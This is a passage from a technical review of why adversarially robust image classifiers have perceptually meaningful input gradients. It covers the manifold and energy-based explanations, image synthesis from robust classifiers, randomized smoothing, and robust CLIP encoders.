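Here $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its off-manifold part. A small $\rho_1$ means the output reacts much less to $u_{\text{off}}$ than to $u$. A small $\rho_2$ means the input gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold.

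Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size shrinks to zero. In the proof, very small noise $u$ changes the output by $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. If each entry of the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average square of that change is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$. For the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second average by the first removes $\sigma^2$ and leaves $\rho_2$. For example, if $f=3a+b$, where $a$ runs along the manifold and $b$ away from it, the gradient is $(3,1)$ and both ratios are $1/(9+1)=0.1$.

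This theorem restates a question about gradients as one about robustness, but it does not show that any actual network has a small $\rho_1$.

Their other theorem concerns the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which gives each label its true probability given the image. That probability is undefined off the manifold, where no images occur, so Srinivas and colleagues assume a slightly blurred distribution that covers the whole space. They also divide each image into a *signal*, the smallest set of pixels that holds all the information about the label, and a *distractor*, the remaining pixels. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

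The theorem is that the input-gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the manifold of signals. The proof starts by differentiating Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

Every term on the right is a score for one class, and scores lie along the data manifold, so the gradient on the left does too. Each score has a signal part and a distractor part. The distractor does not depend on the label, so its part $d(x)$ is the same for every class. Because the label probabilities add up to one, the distractor parts cancel: $d(x)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,d(x)=0$.

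Classification could require less than generation because the right side of the formula contains only differences between the classes' scores. A classifier has to represent how zebras differ from horses, but not the savanna behind them.

Srinivas and colleagues then hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. This is the weakest part of their account, because they define the signal by what predicts the label, not by what people notice. The mask that separates signal from distractor selects whole pixels, so a faint pattern laid over the zebra counts as signal along with the stripes. People could not recognize the high-frequency photographs that Ramesh and colleagues used, yet a network could classify them well.

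The distribution with one strong and many weak features gives a sharper counterexample. All the weak features predict the label, so they are signal, and the Bayes-optimal classifier uses them. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time, any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on this distribution is right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. A Bayes-optimal classifier therefore learns salient features only if the predictive part of an image is also the visible part.

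Srinivas and colleagues point out a further restriction. When a dataset has many varied classes, backgrounds help predict the label, so the whole image may be signal. In that case, even the ideal classifier's gradients would not single out the object.

### Why an even-handed penalty has uneven effects

Common robustness objectives treat all directions in pixel space alike, so it is surprising that they should favor the manifold. The explanation lies in how the penalty combines with the classification loss. With gradient-norm regularization, the loss for one image is

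$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert^2$$

The gradient splits this way because its on-manifold and off-manifold parts are perpendicular. A classifier has to respond differently to different images, and all the images lie on the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold part eventually raises the classification loss. Shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't raise the loss, because there are no training images in those directions, so the optimizer can remove nearly all of it before accuracy suffers.

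Consider a linear model $f=w_a a+w_b b$, and suppose that $b=0$ in every training image. The weight $w_b$ then has no effect on any training prediction, so ordinary gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, whereas any penalty on the size of the weights drives it to zero. More generally, a penalized linear model's weights are exactly a weighted sum of the training images. These weights are also the model's gradient with respect to its input, so the gradient is a weighted sum of training images even though the penalty depends only on the size of the weights.

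Srinivas and colleagues have only an informal argument for deep networks, and they list the lack of a rigorous one as a limitation. Its conclusion also concerns the data manifold, whereas the theorem about the ideal classifier concerns the signal, and the two coincide only when there are no distractors. The argument does yield the testable prediction that a penalty strong enough to reduce sensitivity along the manifold must also reduce accuracy.

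### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. They used gradient-norm regularization, adversarial training, and *randomized smoothing*, which here means training on images with random noise added. They trained networks at many strengths of each objective, with ten random seeds. They also trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code and estimated the manifold from the directions in which the autoencoder's output can move at each image. They then moved images equal distances on and off the estimated manifold and recorded how much the classifier's output changed.

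All three objectives led to the same sequence as their strength increased:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient's similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Above on-manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

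This fits the prediction well, because accuracy and on-manifold sensitivity fell together. It also means that more robustness does not always give better gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found that similarity to the score rose with robustness in existing adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They also trained their own networks on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and accuracy and similarity again both fell in the networks they made excessively robust.

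These experiments estimate the manifold with an autoencoder and cannot separate signal from distractor. Srinivas and colleagues therefore built images in which they knew which part was which. Each image had a handwritten digit to classify and a letter "A" placed at random above or below it. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared the effects. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. The test clearly separates signal from distractor, but it is easy because the distractor is always the same letter.

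The alignment measure has a more serious problem. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to compare the networks' gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but that classifier is unknown, so they used the score from a diffusion model. They computed the score as $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image $x$ with noise level $\sigma$. Before comparing any classifiers, they chose the noise levels at which the score looked best.

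Alignment is therefore measured against a generative model. That model's score covers the whole image, including the background that the ideal classifier would ignore, so a classifier that ignored distractors perfectly would lose some similarity. In the experiments, networks trained without a generative objective acquired gradients like those of a model trained with one. Srinivas and colleagues did not have people rate the gradients, so the link to human judgment remains an assumption.

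### Logits as log-densities

The resemblance to a diffusion model invites the suspicion that robust training is generative training in disguise. The suspicion has a mathematical basis, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out in detail. The joint probability that defines a JEM, $p(x,y=i)=\exp(g(x)_i)/Z$, is available for any softmax classifier, because $Z$ cancels when Bayes' rule turns it back into label probabilities. Any such classifier's logits can therefore serve as log-densities that lack only a normalizing constant. If the $C$ classes are equally common, $p(x\mid y=i)=C\exp(g(x)_i)/Z$. Neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the image, so taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

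$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)=\nabla_x g(x)_i$$

The input-gradient of a logit is thus the score of an implicit model of that class. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses this fact to study both kinds of objective within one network, since interpreting a classifier this way requires no change of architecture. The same fact changes how we can interpret pictures made by maximizing a logit. Following the gradient with a little noise added at each step is *Langevin sampling*, a standard way to draw samples from a density, and following it without noise finds the density's peaks. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue that such pictures show the implicit density and may reveal little about how the classifier tells classes apart.

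But standard classifiers, whose gradients look like noise, also have an implicit density, and training on labels does not determine it. Softmax is *shift-invariant*, so adding the same function $c(x)$ to every logit changes no prediction, as in a JEM, but it adds $\nabla_x c(x)$ to every logit's gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\nabla_x g(x)_i+\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\nabla_x g(x)_j$, stays the same because the two copies of $\nabla_x c(x)$ cancel.

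The freedom is complete. Let $q(x)$ be any density that is positive everywhere, and choose

$$c(x)=\log q(x)-\log\sum_j\exp(g(x)_j)$$

The exponentials of the new logits then add up to $q(x)$, so the classifier's implicit density of images is $q$. The same predictions are compatible with an implicit density that favors zebras or one that favors static. The adversarial training loss is also the same in both cases, since it depends only on the label probabilities of perturbed images.

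In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Srinivas and colleagues took gradients before the softmax, and their main comparison summed the gradients of all ten logits. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make that sum zero without changing any prediction. They found the same pattern using only the predicted class's logit and a class-conditional diffusion model, but shifting all the logits equally can also change a single logit's gradient without changing predictions. The alignment they measured therefore depends on the networks that training happened to produce with a particular architecture and optimizer, and not only on the networks' robust predictions.

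Gradients of the loss avoid the problem of the added function, but they can still be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative for a pixel by up to 10. Such ripples barely increase cross-entropy, but they would greatly increase a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient. This is one reason to expect a robust network's gradients to be more informative than a standard network's.

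### Half of a generative objective

Srinivas and Fleuret also found a closer connection between robustness objectives and generative ones. Score matching, which fits a model's score to that of the data, does not require knowing the data's score, because one can rewrite its objective, up to a constant, as

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2\log p(x)\Big]$$

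The Hessian trace in the score-matching objective adds up the second derivatives of the log-density. It falls when the log-density curves downward around real images, as it does at a peak. The objective's other term, the squared norm of the gradient, becomes the penalty used in gradient-norm regularization when a logit replaces the log-density. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured from this overlap that score matching and adversarial training would have similar effects.

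Minimizing $J$ fits the model to the data only if $J$ includes the trace. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with variance $v$, and the model is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance $u$. Then $J=v/(2u^2)-1/u$, which is lowest at $u=v$, where the model matches the data. Without the trace, only $v/(2u^2)$ remains, and it keeps falling as $u$ grows, so minimizing it makes the model ever flatter. A gradient penalty alone therefore doesn't fit a distribution. In a classifier, cross-entropy keeps the logits from becoming flat, but it only requires them to differ between classes.

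Srinivas and Fleuret reported that networks with gradient-norm regularization seemed to model the density of images without being trained to, but the researchers could not explain why.

### The conjecture about GANs

An older explanation for why robust classifiers resemble generative models is that adversarial training and GANs both solve a min-max problem. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues took a test image, followed a robust network's gradient until the image looked like another class, and blended the original with the result. The blended images looked plausible, much like the intermediate images when a GAN moves from one image to another. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the shared min-max problem "may be at the root of this effect".

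Later results count against the conjecture. Gradient-norm regularization and randomized smoothing have no inner maximization, yet in the experiments on CIFAR-10 they increased alignment as much as adversarial training did. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) also trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise and used them to generate pictures. With noise of strength 24 on the 0 to 255 scale, the pictures contained recognizable cars, birds and ships. At 16 the shape of a ship was still visible, and at 8 objects were hard to make out, although the three classifiers were almost equally accurate. Some of the effect evidently does not require a min-max problem. VAEs do not have one either, and Tsipras and colleagues themselves listed them among the models that interpolate smoothly.

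The maximization does make training more efficient. Zhu and colleagues describe random noise as a "blind" adversary, which needs larger changes than a directed search to achieve the same effect. In the example with 900 weak features, independent noise mostly cancels out when the features are summed, while a coordinated shift of the same size reverses the sum.

### Adversarial training as the shaping of an energy

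Several groups have looked for a generative process inside adversarial training by rewriting it in terms of *energy*, which is the negative of a log-density without its normalizing constant. Low energy means high probability. Using the logits as Grathwohl and colleagues did, Zhu and colleagues define one energy for an image with its label and another for the image alone:

$$E(x,y)=-g(x)_y,\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_j\exp(g(x)_j)$$

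The cross-entropy loss is then exactly the difference between them, $E(x,y)-E(x)$.

Training an energy-based model usually involves moving random images downhill in energy, then updating the weights to raise the energy of the resulting images and lower the energy of real ones. Adversarial training moves a real image uphill in $E(x,y)$, then updates the weights to lower the energy of the result. Zhu and colleagues argue that both procedures make the energy low and flat around real data. In a standard classifier, the energy is steep around a real image and reaches its minimum elsewhere, so moving downhill leads away from realistic images.

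Zhu and colleagues tracked the energies over 50 passes through CIFAR-10. The attacks raised $E(x,y)$ throughout training and the updates lowered it again, as the theory requires. But the updates raised $E(x)$ about as often as they lowered it. They concluded that classification training does not optimize $E(x)$ well, and they generated better images when they left it out of the gradient. They describe the flattening of $E(x,y)$ as a by-product of adversarial training.

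A stronger version of the disguise argument concerns $E(x)$. An attack that aims for any wrong label raises $E(x,y)-E(x)$, which it can do partly by lowering $E(x)$. Beadini and Masi (2023) reported that attacks shift the energy until its magnitude exceeds that of natural images. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, confirmed with several attacks on non-robust networks that the altered images were more probable than real ones under the network's implicit density. When adversarial training then reduces the loss on such an image, it tends to raise $E(x)$ there. Training an energy-based model likewise moves its samples to lower energy and then raises the energy there. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* that other researchers have therefore described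 adversarial examples as implicit negative samples.

The analogy has limits. Adversarial examples stay within a small distance of real images, so adversarial training never directly raises the energy of images of static or nonexistent objects. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label have the opposite effect on $E(x)$. The updates in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also did not steadily raise $E(x)$.

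Robust training also does not appear to fit a density to the images. According to *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), training an energy-based model should give adversarial images higher energy than real ones, because adversarial images lie in regions of low density. Standard networks often give them lower energy. Mirza and colleagues compared eight robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49 to 71 percent, and found that the difference in energy between real and attacked images tended toward zero as robustness increased. Evening out the energies makes the density smoother, but it does not give real images a higher density than altered ones.

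Zhu and colleagues tried to measure the fit directly with the score-matching objective $J$, for which lower values are better. For the class-conditional energy, the value was 6.97 for a standard classifier, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one and 0.33 for a JEM. For the energy of the image alone, the values were 23.08, 3.12 and 1.44. The lower values after adversarial training could mean that it partly replaces a density term, but they may only reflect smaller gradients near real images, which a robustness objective produces anyway. A network whose logits never changed would have no gradient or curvature, so its value would be 0, better than all of these.

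If robustness and density modeling were the same thing, the most robust classifiers should also be the best generators. Mirza and colleagues found that newer, more robust classifiers needed more steps than an older one to produce meaningful images. Image quality results were mixed on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better matches. When training limited the change to each pixel, the older classifier scored 72 and a much more robust newer one scored 97. When training limited the total size of the change, the newer method did better, with 31 against 45.

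These figures also depend on where the search for an image began. Mirza and colleagues started it from the main patterns of variation in real training images of the class. When they started from random noise with the newer network, the distance was 357. Much of the information about what images look like had therefore come from the starting point rather than the classifier.

Recent work treats the energy of a robust classifier more as something to control than as a finished generative model. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* that the gap between the energies of real and attacked images behaves very differently once adversarial training begins to overfit, and that penalizing this gap reduces the overfitting. They also found that robust classifiers used as generators have difficulty producing images that are both good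 and varied.

Yin and colleagues add a separate generative loss to a robust classifier. They start from unrelated images, change them to lower their energy, and train the network to tell the results from real images. Adversarial training on the labels still helps because it keeps the energy's gradients bounded, whereas they grew uncontrollably under standard training. This suggests that robust training is a good foundation for a generative objective but isn't one itself, since there would otherwise be much less reason to add a separate loss.

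The method also shows that a network may need to learn little of a density to generate images. Yin and colleagues proved that at the optimum of their combined objective, $g(x)_y=\log p(y\mid x)$ and $E(x)=0$ wherever real images occur. The network learns which images are possible but not how probable each one is. Among possible images, the gradient of a label's logit is the gradient of that label's log-probability.

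### What the disguise reading would mean for necessity

If the adversarial loss did reward a network for modeling images, robust classifiers would have a generative objective, so they would no longer be counterexamples to the claim that salient features need one. But the claim would matter much less in practice, because someone could still get a classifier with salient features by training it on labels and small perturbations, without a decoder, a generator or samples from the model. This would not support the narrower claim that classifiers need to reconstruct their inputs, since an energy function does not reconstruct them.

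Adversarial training is hard to interpret as implicitly generative because the softmax is shift-invariant. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the density of images that the logits imply but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot train the network to imply the right density. Gradient-norm regularization can restrict the implied density if it applies to the logits, but it favors flatness. If robust networks still learn something like a model of images, the likely causes are the architecture, the optimizer and the pressure toward smoothness. That would be evidence against the claim that classifiers need a generative objective.

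Part of the disguise reading does survive, and randomized smoothing shows it most clearly. A network trained to label noisy images has the lowest possible loss when it gives the true probability of each label for a noisy image $\tilde x$. Differentiating Bayes' rule for that case gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(y\mid\tilde x)=\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(\tilde x\mid y)-\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(\tilde x)$$

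Both terms on the right are scores of noisy images, which diffusion models learn. The gradient of the best possible noise-trained classifier therefore equals the difference between the scores learned by two diffusion models, one trained on the class and one on all images. This would explain much of the resemblance that Srinivas and colleagues measured, even if the classifier contains no hidden density of images, because it only has to learn the difference between the scores, not each score separately.

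If learning this difference counted as generative modeling, as a defender of the necessity claim could argue, then every classifier that estimates label probabilities correctly would be generative, whatever loss it was trained with, because the same identity holds without the noise. This would include the standard networks whose gradients look like noise, so the claim could not explain why robust networks are different.

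## Images produced by robust classifiers trained only on labels

Since 2017, researchers have produced several possible counterexamples to the claim that classifiers need a generative objective to learn perceptually meaningful features. In each case, they trained a network with a robustness objective, plotted its input gradients or used them to change an image, and checked whether the result was recognizable.

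### Networks with a gradient penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs, and a set of character images called notMNIST. They used a form of gradient-norm regularization that dates from 1992:

$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert_2^2$$

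$H$ is the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the network's prediction $\hat y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalized networks had smoother input-gradients than ordinary ones, and these gradients made more intuitive sense as explanations of the predictions. Ross and Doshi-Velez said they could not quantify this comparison.

If a network relies on what people see in a digit, an attack should have to change what people see to fool it. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this by altering images until a network gave a chosen wrong label, then asking eleven people which labels seemed most and second-most plausible. People picked the attack's label as the most plausible for 2.0 percent of the handwritten digits when the attack was on an ordinary network, and for 16.4 percent when it was on a penalized network. For house numbers, the figures were 40.0 and 46.3 percent.

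The penalized networks also scored higher on a looser measure, which counted how often a network's mistake was "reasonable". They scored 41.8 percent versus 26.0 percent on handwritten digits, and 81.5 percent versus 63.3 percent on house numbers. These differences narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The measure also counted images that participants couldn't recognize as any digit, so a high score partly reflects ruined images as well as convincing ones.

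The participants saw no images from adversarially trained networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez plotted the gradients of such networks and found them only slightly clearer than those of ordinary networks. But in their adversarial training, they computed each perturbation with a single gradient step and gave unaltered images half the weight in the loss. Later experiments used stronger attacks, which may explain their different results.

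### Gradients and large changes after adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges related ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "turtle". Their only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the gradients for display. The gradients followed edges and other visible features of the objects, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Loss gradients also don't have the ambiguity of single logits.

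Tsipras and colleagues altered test images by following the gradient that increased a network's loss, allowing much larger changes than in training. They measured each change as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The limit rose from 1 in training to 40 in this experiment for Restricted ImageNet, and from 0.314 to 4.7 for CIFAR-10. Images altered using a robust network took on features of another class and could often pass for members of it, while those altered using an ordinary network under the same limit looked like the originals with added noise.

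The optimizer had no target class, so the features came from the network's gradient. The gradient also stayed meaningful at 40 times the small distance limit used in training, even though adversarial training controls the network's output only within that limit.

### Recovering an image from its representation

Engstrom and colleagues found in their representation-matching test that ordinary networks gave nearly the same representation to two unrelated pictures. They repeated the test on ResNet-50s that they had trained adversarially on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet.

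They picked a starting image at random, often of a different kind of object from the target, and adjusted its pixels for 10,000 steps to bring its representation close to the target's. The objective did not penalize unnatural images, and the limit on the total change was too large to matter. With the robust network, the resulting image shared the target's main features but did not match it exactly, and this held for different starting images.

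The method also worked when starting from random noise, and with targets from ImageNet classes that the robust network had never seen in training. The network had therefore kept more information about an image than its label. Engstrom and colleagues also measured how close the two representations could get when the altered image had to stay near its starting point. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the permitted change was much larger than any used in its training.

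These results are directly relevant to the argument for reconstruction losses, because the network kept enough information to reconstruct an image approximately even though its loss had no reconstruction term.

### Maximizing one unit at a time

Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the test that maximizes a single entry of the representation, or unit, again without favoring natural images. In the robust network, maximizing a given unit produced the same recognizable pattern whatever the starting image. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly contained the same pattern, so it was not simply an artifact of the optimization.

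Some units corresponded to features a person could name, such as stripes or red limbs. Engstrom and colleagues could add stripes to an animal in a photograph by increasing the stripe unit's activation until it exceeded every other unit's. Stopping at that point left the rest of the photograph intact. This is better evidence on whether classifiers need a generative objective than an image of a whole class, because the network's final layer is a weighted sum of these units.

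Ordinary networks again produced mostly meaningless pictures. This was true even of VGG16, an older convolutional network that other researchers had found easier to visualize. Randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search improved VGG16's pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues still judged them much harder to make out than the robust network's.

The robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 classified 92.4 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the ordinary one. On the full ImageNet, the figures were 57.9 and 76.1 percent. Even if the robust networks have salient features, their images don't rule out the possibility that a *highly accurate* classifier with such features needs something more than robust training on labels.

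### Generating images from a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, went further and used robust classifiers as image generators. Following a gradient from a fixed starting point always leads to the same picture, so they needed varied starting points. For each class $y$ they computed the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the training images, and drew a random seed $x_0$ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. A seed looks like a blurry patch of color. They then changed it to lower the classifier's loss for class $y$:

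$$x=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps with $\varepsilon=40$. They showed randomly chosen samples instead of the best ones, and the pictures were varied and often realistic.

They scored the results in two ways. The *Inception Score* uses a separate, pretrained classifier to label the generated images:

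$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is that classifier's label distribution for one image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all images. The score is high when each image gets a confident label and the labels differ between images. The other measure was the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better.

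| Source of images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | Fréchet distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

BigGAN was then the leading GAN for ImageNet, and WGAN-GP is an earlier GAN. On ImageNet, the robust classifier scored better than BigGAN on one measure and much worse on the other.

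The Inception Score and the Fréchet distance disagree because each leaves out something different. An image made by maximizing a class score is technically an adversarial example, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The classifier used to compute the Inception Score is therefore likely to be very confident about these images, whether or not they look right. The score also doesn't compare generated images with real ones. A generator that produced a single picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each classified with complete confidence, would score 1,000, three times as much as real photographs. The Fréchet distance would penalize such a generator heavily because it compares the spread of features in generated and real images. It also suits GANs, which are trained to produce samples that a discriminator can't tell from real data.

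Differences in resolution also complicate the comparison of Inception scores. BigGAN scored 233.1 at 256 by 256 pixels and 166.5 at 128 by 128, while the robust classifier's images were 224 by 224. The Fréchet distance is better evidence here, and it suggests that the robust classifier learned what makes an image look like a member of its class without learning the distribution of such images. That is enough for a counterexample to the claim that classifiers need generative objectives, because the claim is about the features a classifier learns rather than how well it generates images.

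The classifier used to generate the ImageNet images was only 45 percent accurate. Evidently, a network can misclassify most photographs and still learn features good enough to generate recognizable images of many classes.

The seeds also contributed to the images. They were drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the right class, which is itself a crude generative model and provides typical colors and their rough layout. Engstrom and colleagues' inversions started from noise instead, but they used the representation of a real image. Mirza and colleagues found that a later robust classifier produced far worse pictures without seeds of this kind.

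Santurkar and colleagues also used the method to convert between horses and zebras. They trained robust classifiers to separate the two and followed the gradient from one class toward the other. A network trained with a limit on the total change added or removed stripes. One trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the conversion of zebras into horses failed. Blue sky is easy to see, so robust training had worked as expected from the invariance argument, but a person would not use sky to recognize a horse. Robust training can stop a classifier from relying on invisible patterns without making it rely on the object. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using harder datasets, since a classifier can't separate many classes well using backgrounds.

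### The same effect without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues with the full form of randomized smoothing, which adds noise at test time as well as in training. The smoothed classifier averages a network's predictions $f$ over many noisy copies of the image:

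$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

This kind of robustness can be proved. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed scores of the two leading classes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, no change to the image smaller than $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$ can alter the predicted class. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.05$, this bound is 0.73.

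Kaur and colleagues used an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained only on noisy images, without any search for adversarial examples. They used it to alter images, allowing changes of size 40. The altered images came to look like the target class, while those altered using an ordinary network did not. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed classifier made little visible difference. These findings extend the CIFAR-10 results of Srinivas and colleagues to large photographs.

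The amount of noise affected how well the parts fitted together. With $\sigma=1$ the optimizer tended to produce a single instance of the target, while with $\sigma=0.25$ it scattered features of the target around the image. Even at $\sigma=0.5$, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The network had learned what parts of a solar dish look like, but its score depended little on whether the image contained exactly one dish.

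Two details of the method weaken the result somewhat. To compute each gradient, Kaur and colleagues averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image, and the ordinary network in their comparison got no such averaging. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the averaging instead of the training. They also got more convincing pictures by maximizing the target's logit than by minimizing cross-entropy. Given the ambiguity of single logits, part of what makes these pictures convincing may be unrelated to how the network classifies. (Their estimate of the cross-entropy gradient was also biased, which may account for some of the difference.)

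### Whether gradients mark the features a network uses

A gradient image can look right without accurately showing what the network relies on. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether large input-gradients mark the useful pixels, without relying on human visual judgment. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size and made two copies of the dataset, one keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and the other only the lowest-ranked, with the rest set to zero. They then trained a new network on each copy and compared the accuracies. If large gradients do mark the useful pixels, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

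For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, whenever copies of the images kept less than 40 percent of the pixels, a new network trained on the pixels with the largest gradients did worse than one trained on those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, and their advantage grew with the size of the perturbations allowed in training. This is good evidence that the gradients of robust networks point to predictive parts of an image. It doesn't show that people would find those parts salient, since a new network can learn from patterns that people can't see.

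To find out what was going wrong in ordinary networks, Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew which part was informative. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a square pattern that was the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost no predictions, so both kinds of network were using the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted the square as well, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

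Shah and colleagues use the term *feature leakage* for when the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted it correctly. They also proved a version of this result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their setup, the useful signal can appear in any of several blocks, and the remaining blocks contain only noise. A classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have gradients of equal size in every block where the signal might be, and zero in the noise blocks.

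The ordinary networks in the two-block experiment had messy gradients even though they relied on the digit, so the messy gradients in Tsipras and colleagues' pictures don't show that an ordinary network relies on invisible patterns. The contrast between their noisy and clean pictures probably exaggerates how much the networks' features differ. The attacks and inversions are better evidence of a real difference, because they change an ordinary network's output completely while hardly changing the image.

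### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the early experiments used ResNets trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, moved to image encoders from CLIP and from DINO, some of them vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and some convolutional. They made a pretrained encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ robust by fine-tuning a copy $\phi$ to reduce

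$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\ \lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

A copy of CLIP's image encoder learns to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. This training uses no labels, and it compares embeddings instead of reconstructing pixels. CLIP itself learned from captions, without a generative loss.

Croce and colleagues repeated the inversion test with CLIP encoders. They started from a plain gray image and changed it to make its code more similar to that of a chosen photograph. The robust encoder produced a picture whose content matched the photograph, while the original encoder produced only noise. So the effect is not limited to ResNets or to training on class labels.

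They also compared the encoders with people, using a dataset called NIGHTS, in which people judged which of two images was more like a third. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the encoder agreed with them:

| Encoder | Original | Robust | Original, tuned on NIGHTS | Robust, tuned on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
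| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 95.0 |

Robust fine-tuning improved agreement with human judgments for all four encoders, by about six points for two of them. After tuning on those judgments, the gap between the robust and original encoders nearly closed. This suggests that the original encoders already held most of the information that people use, and that robust training mainly gave it more weight. On a second dataset of distorted image patches, the robust encoders kept a lead of two to four points even after the tuning.

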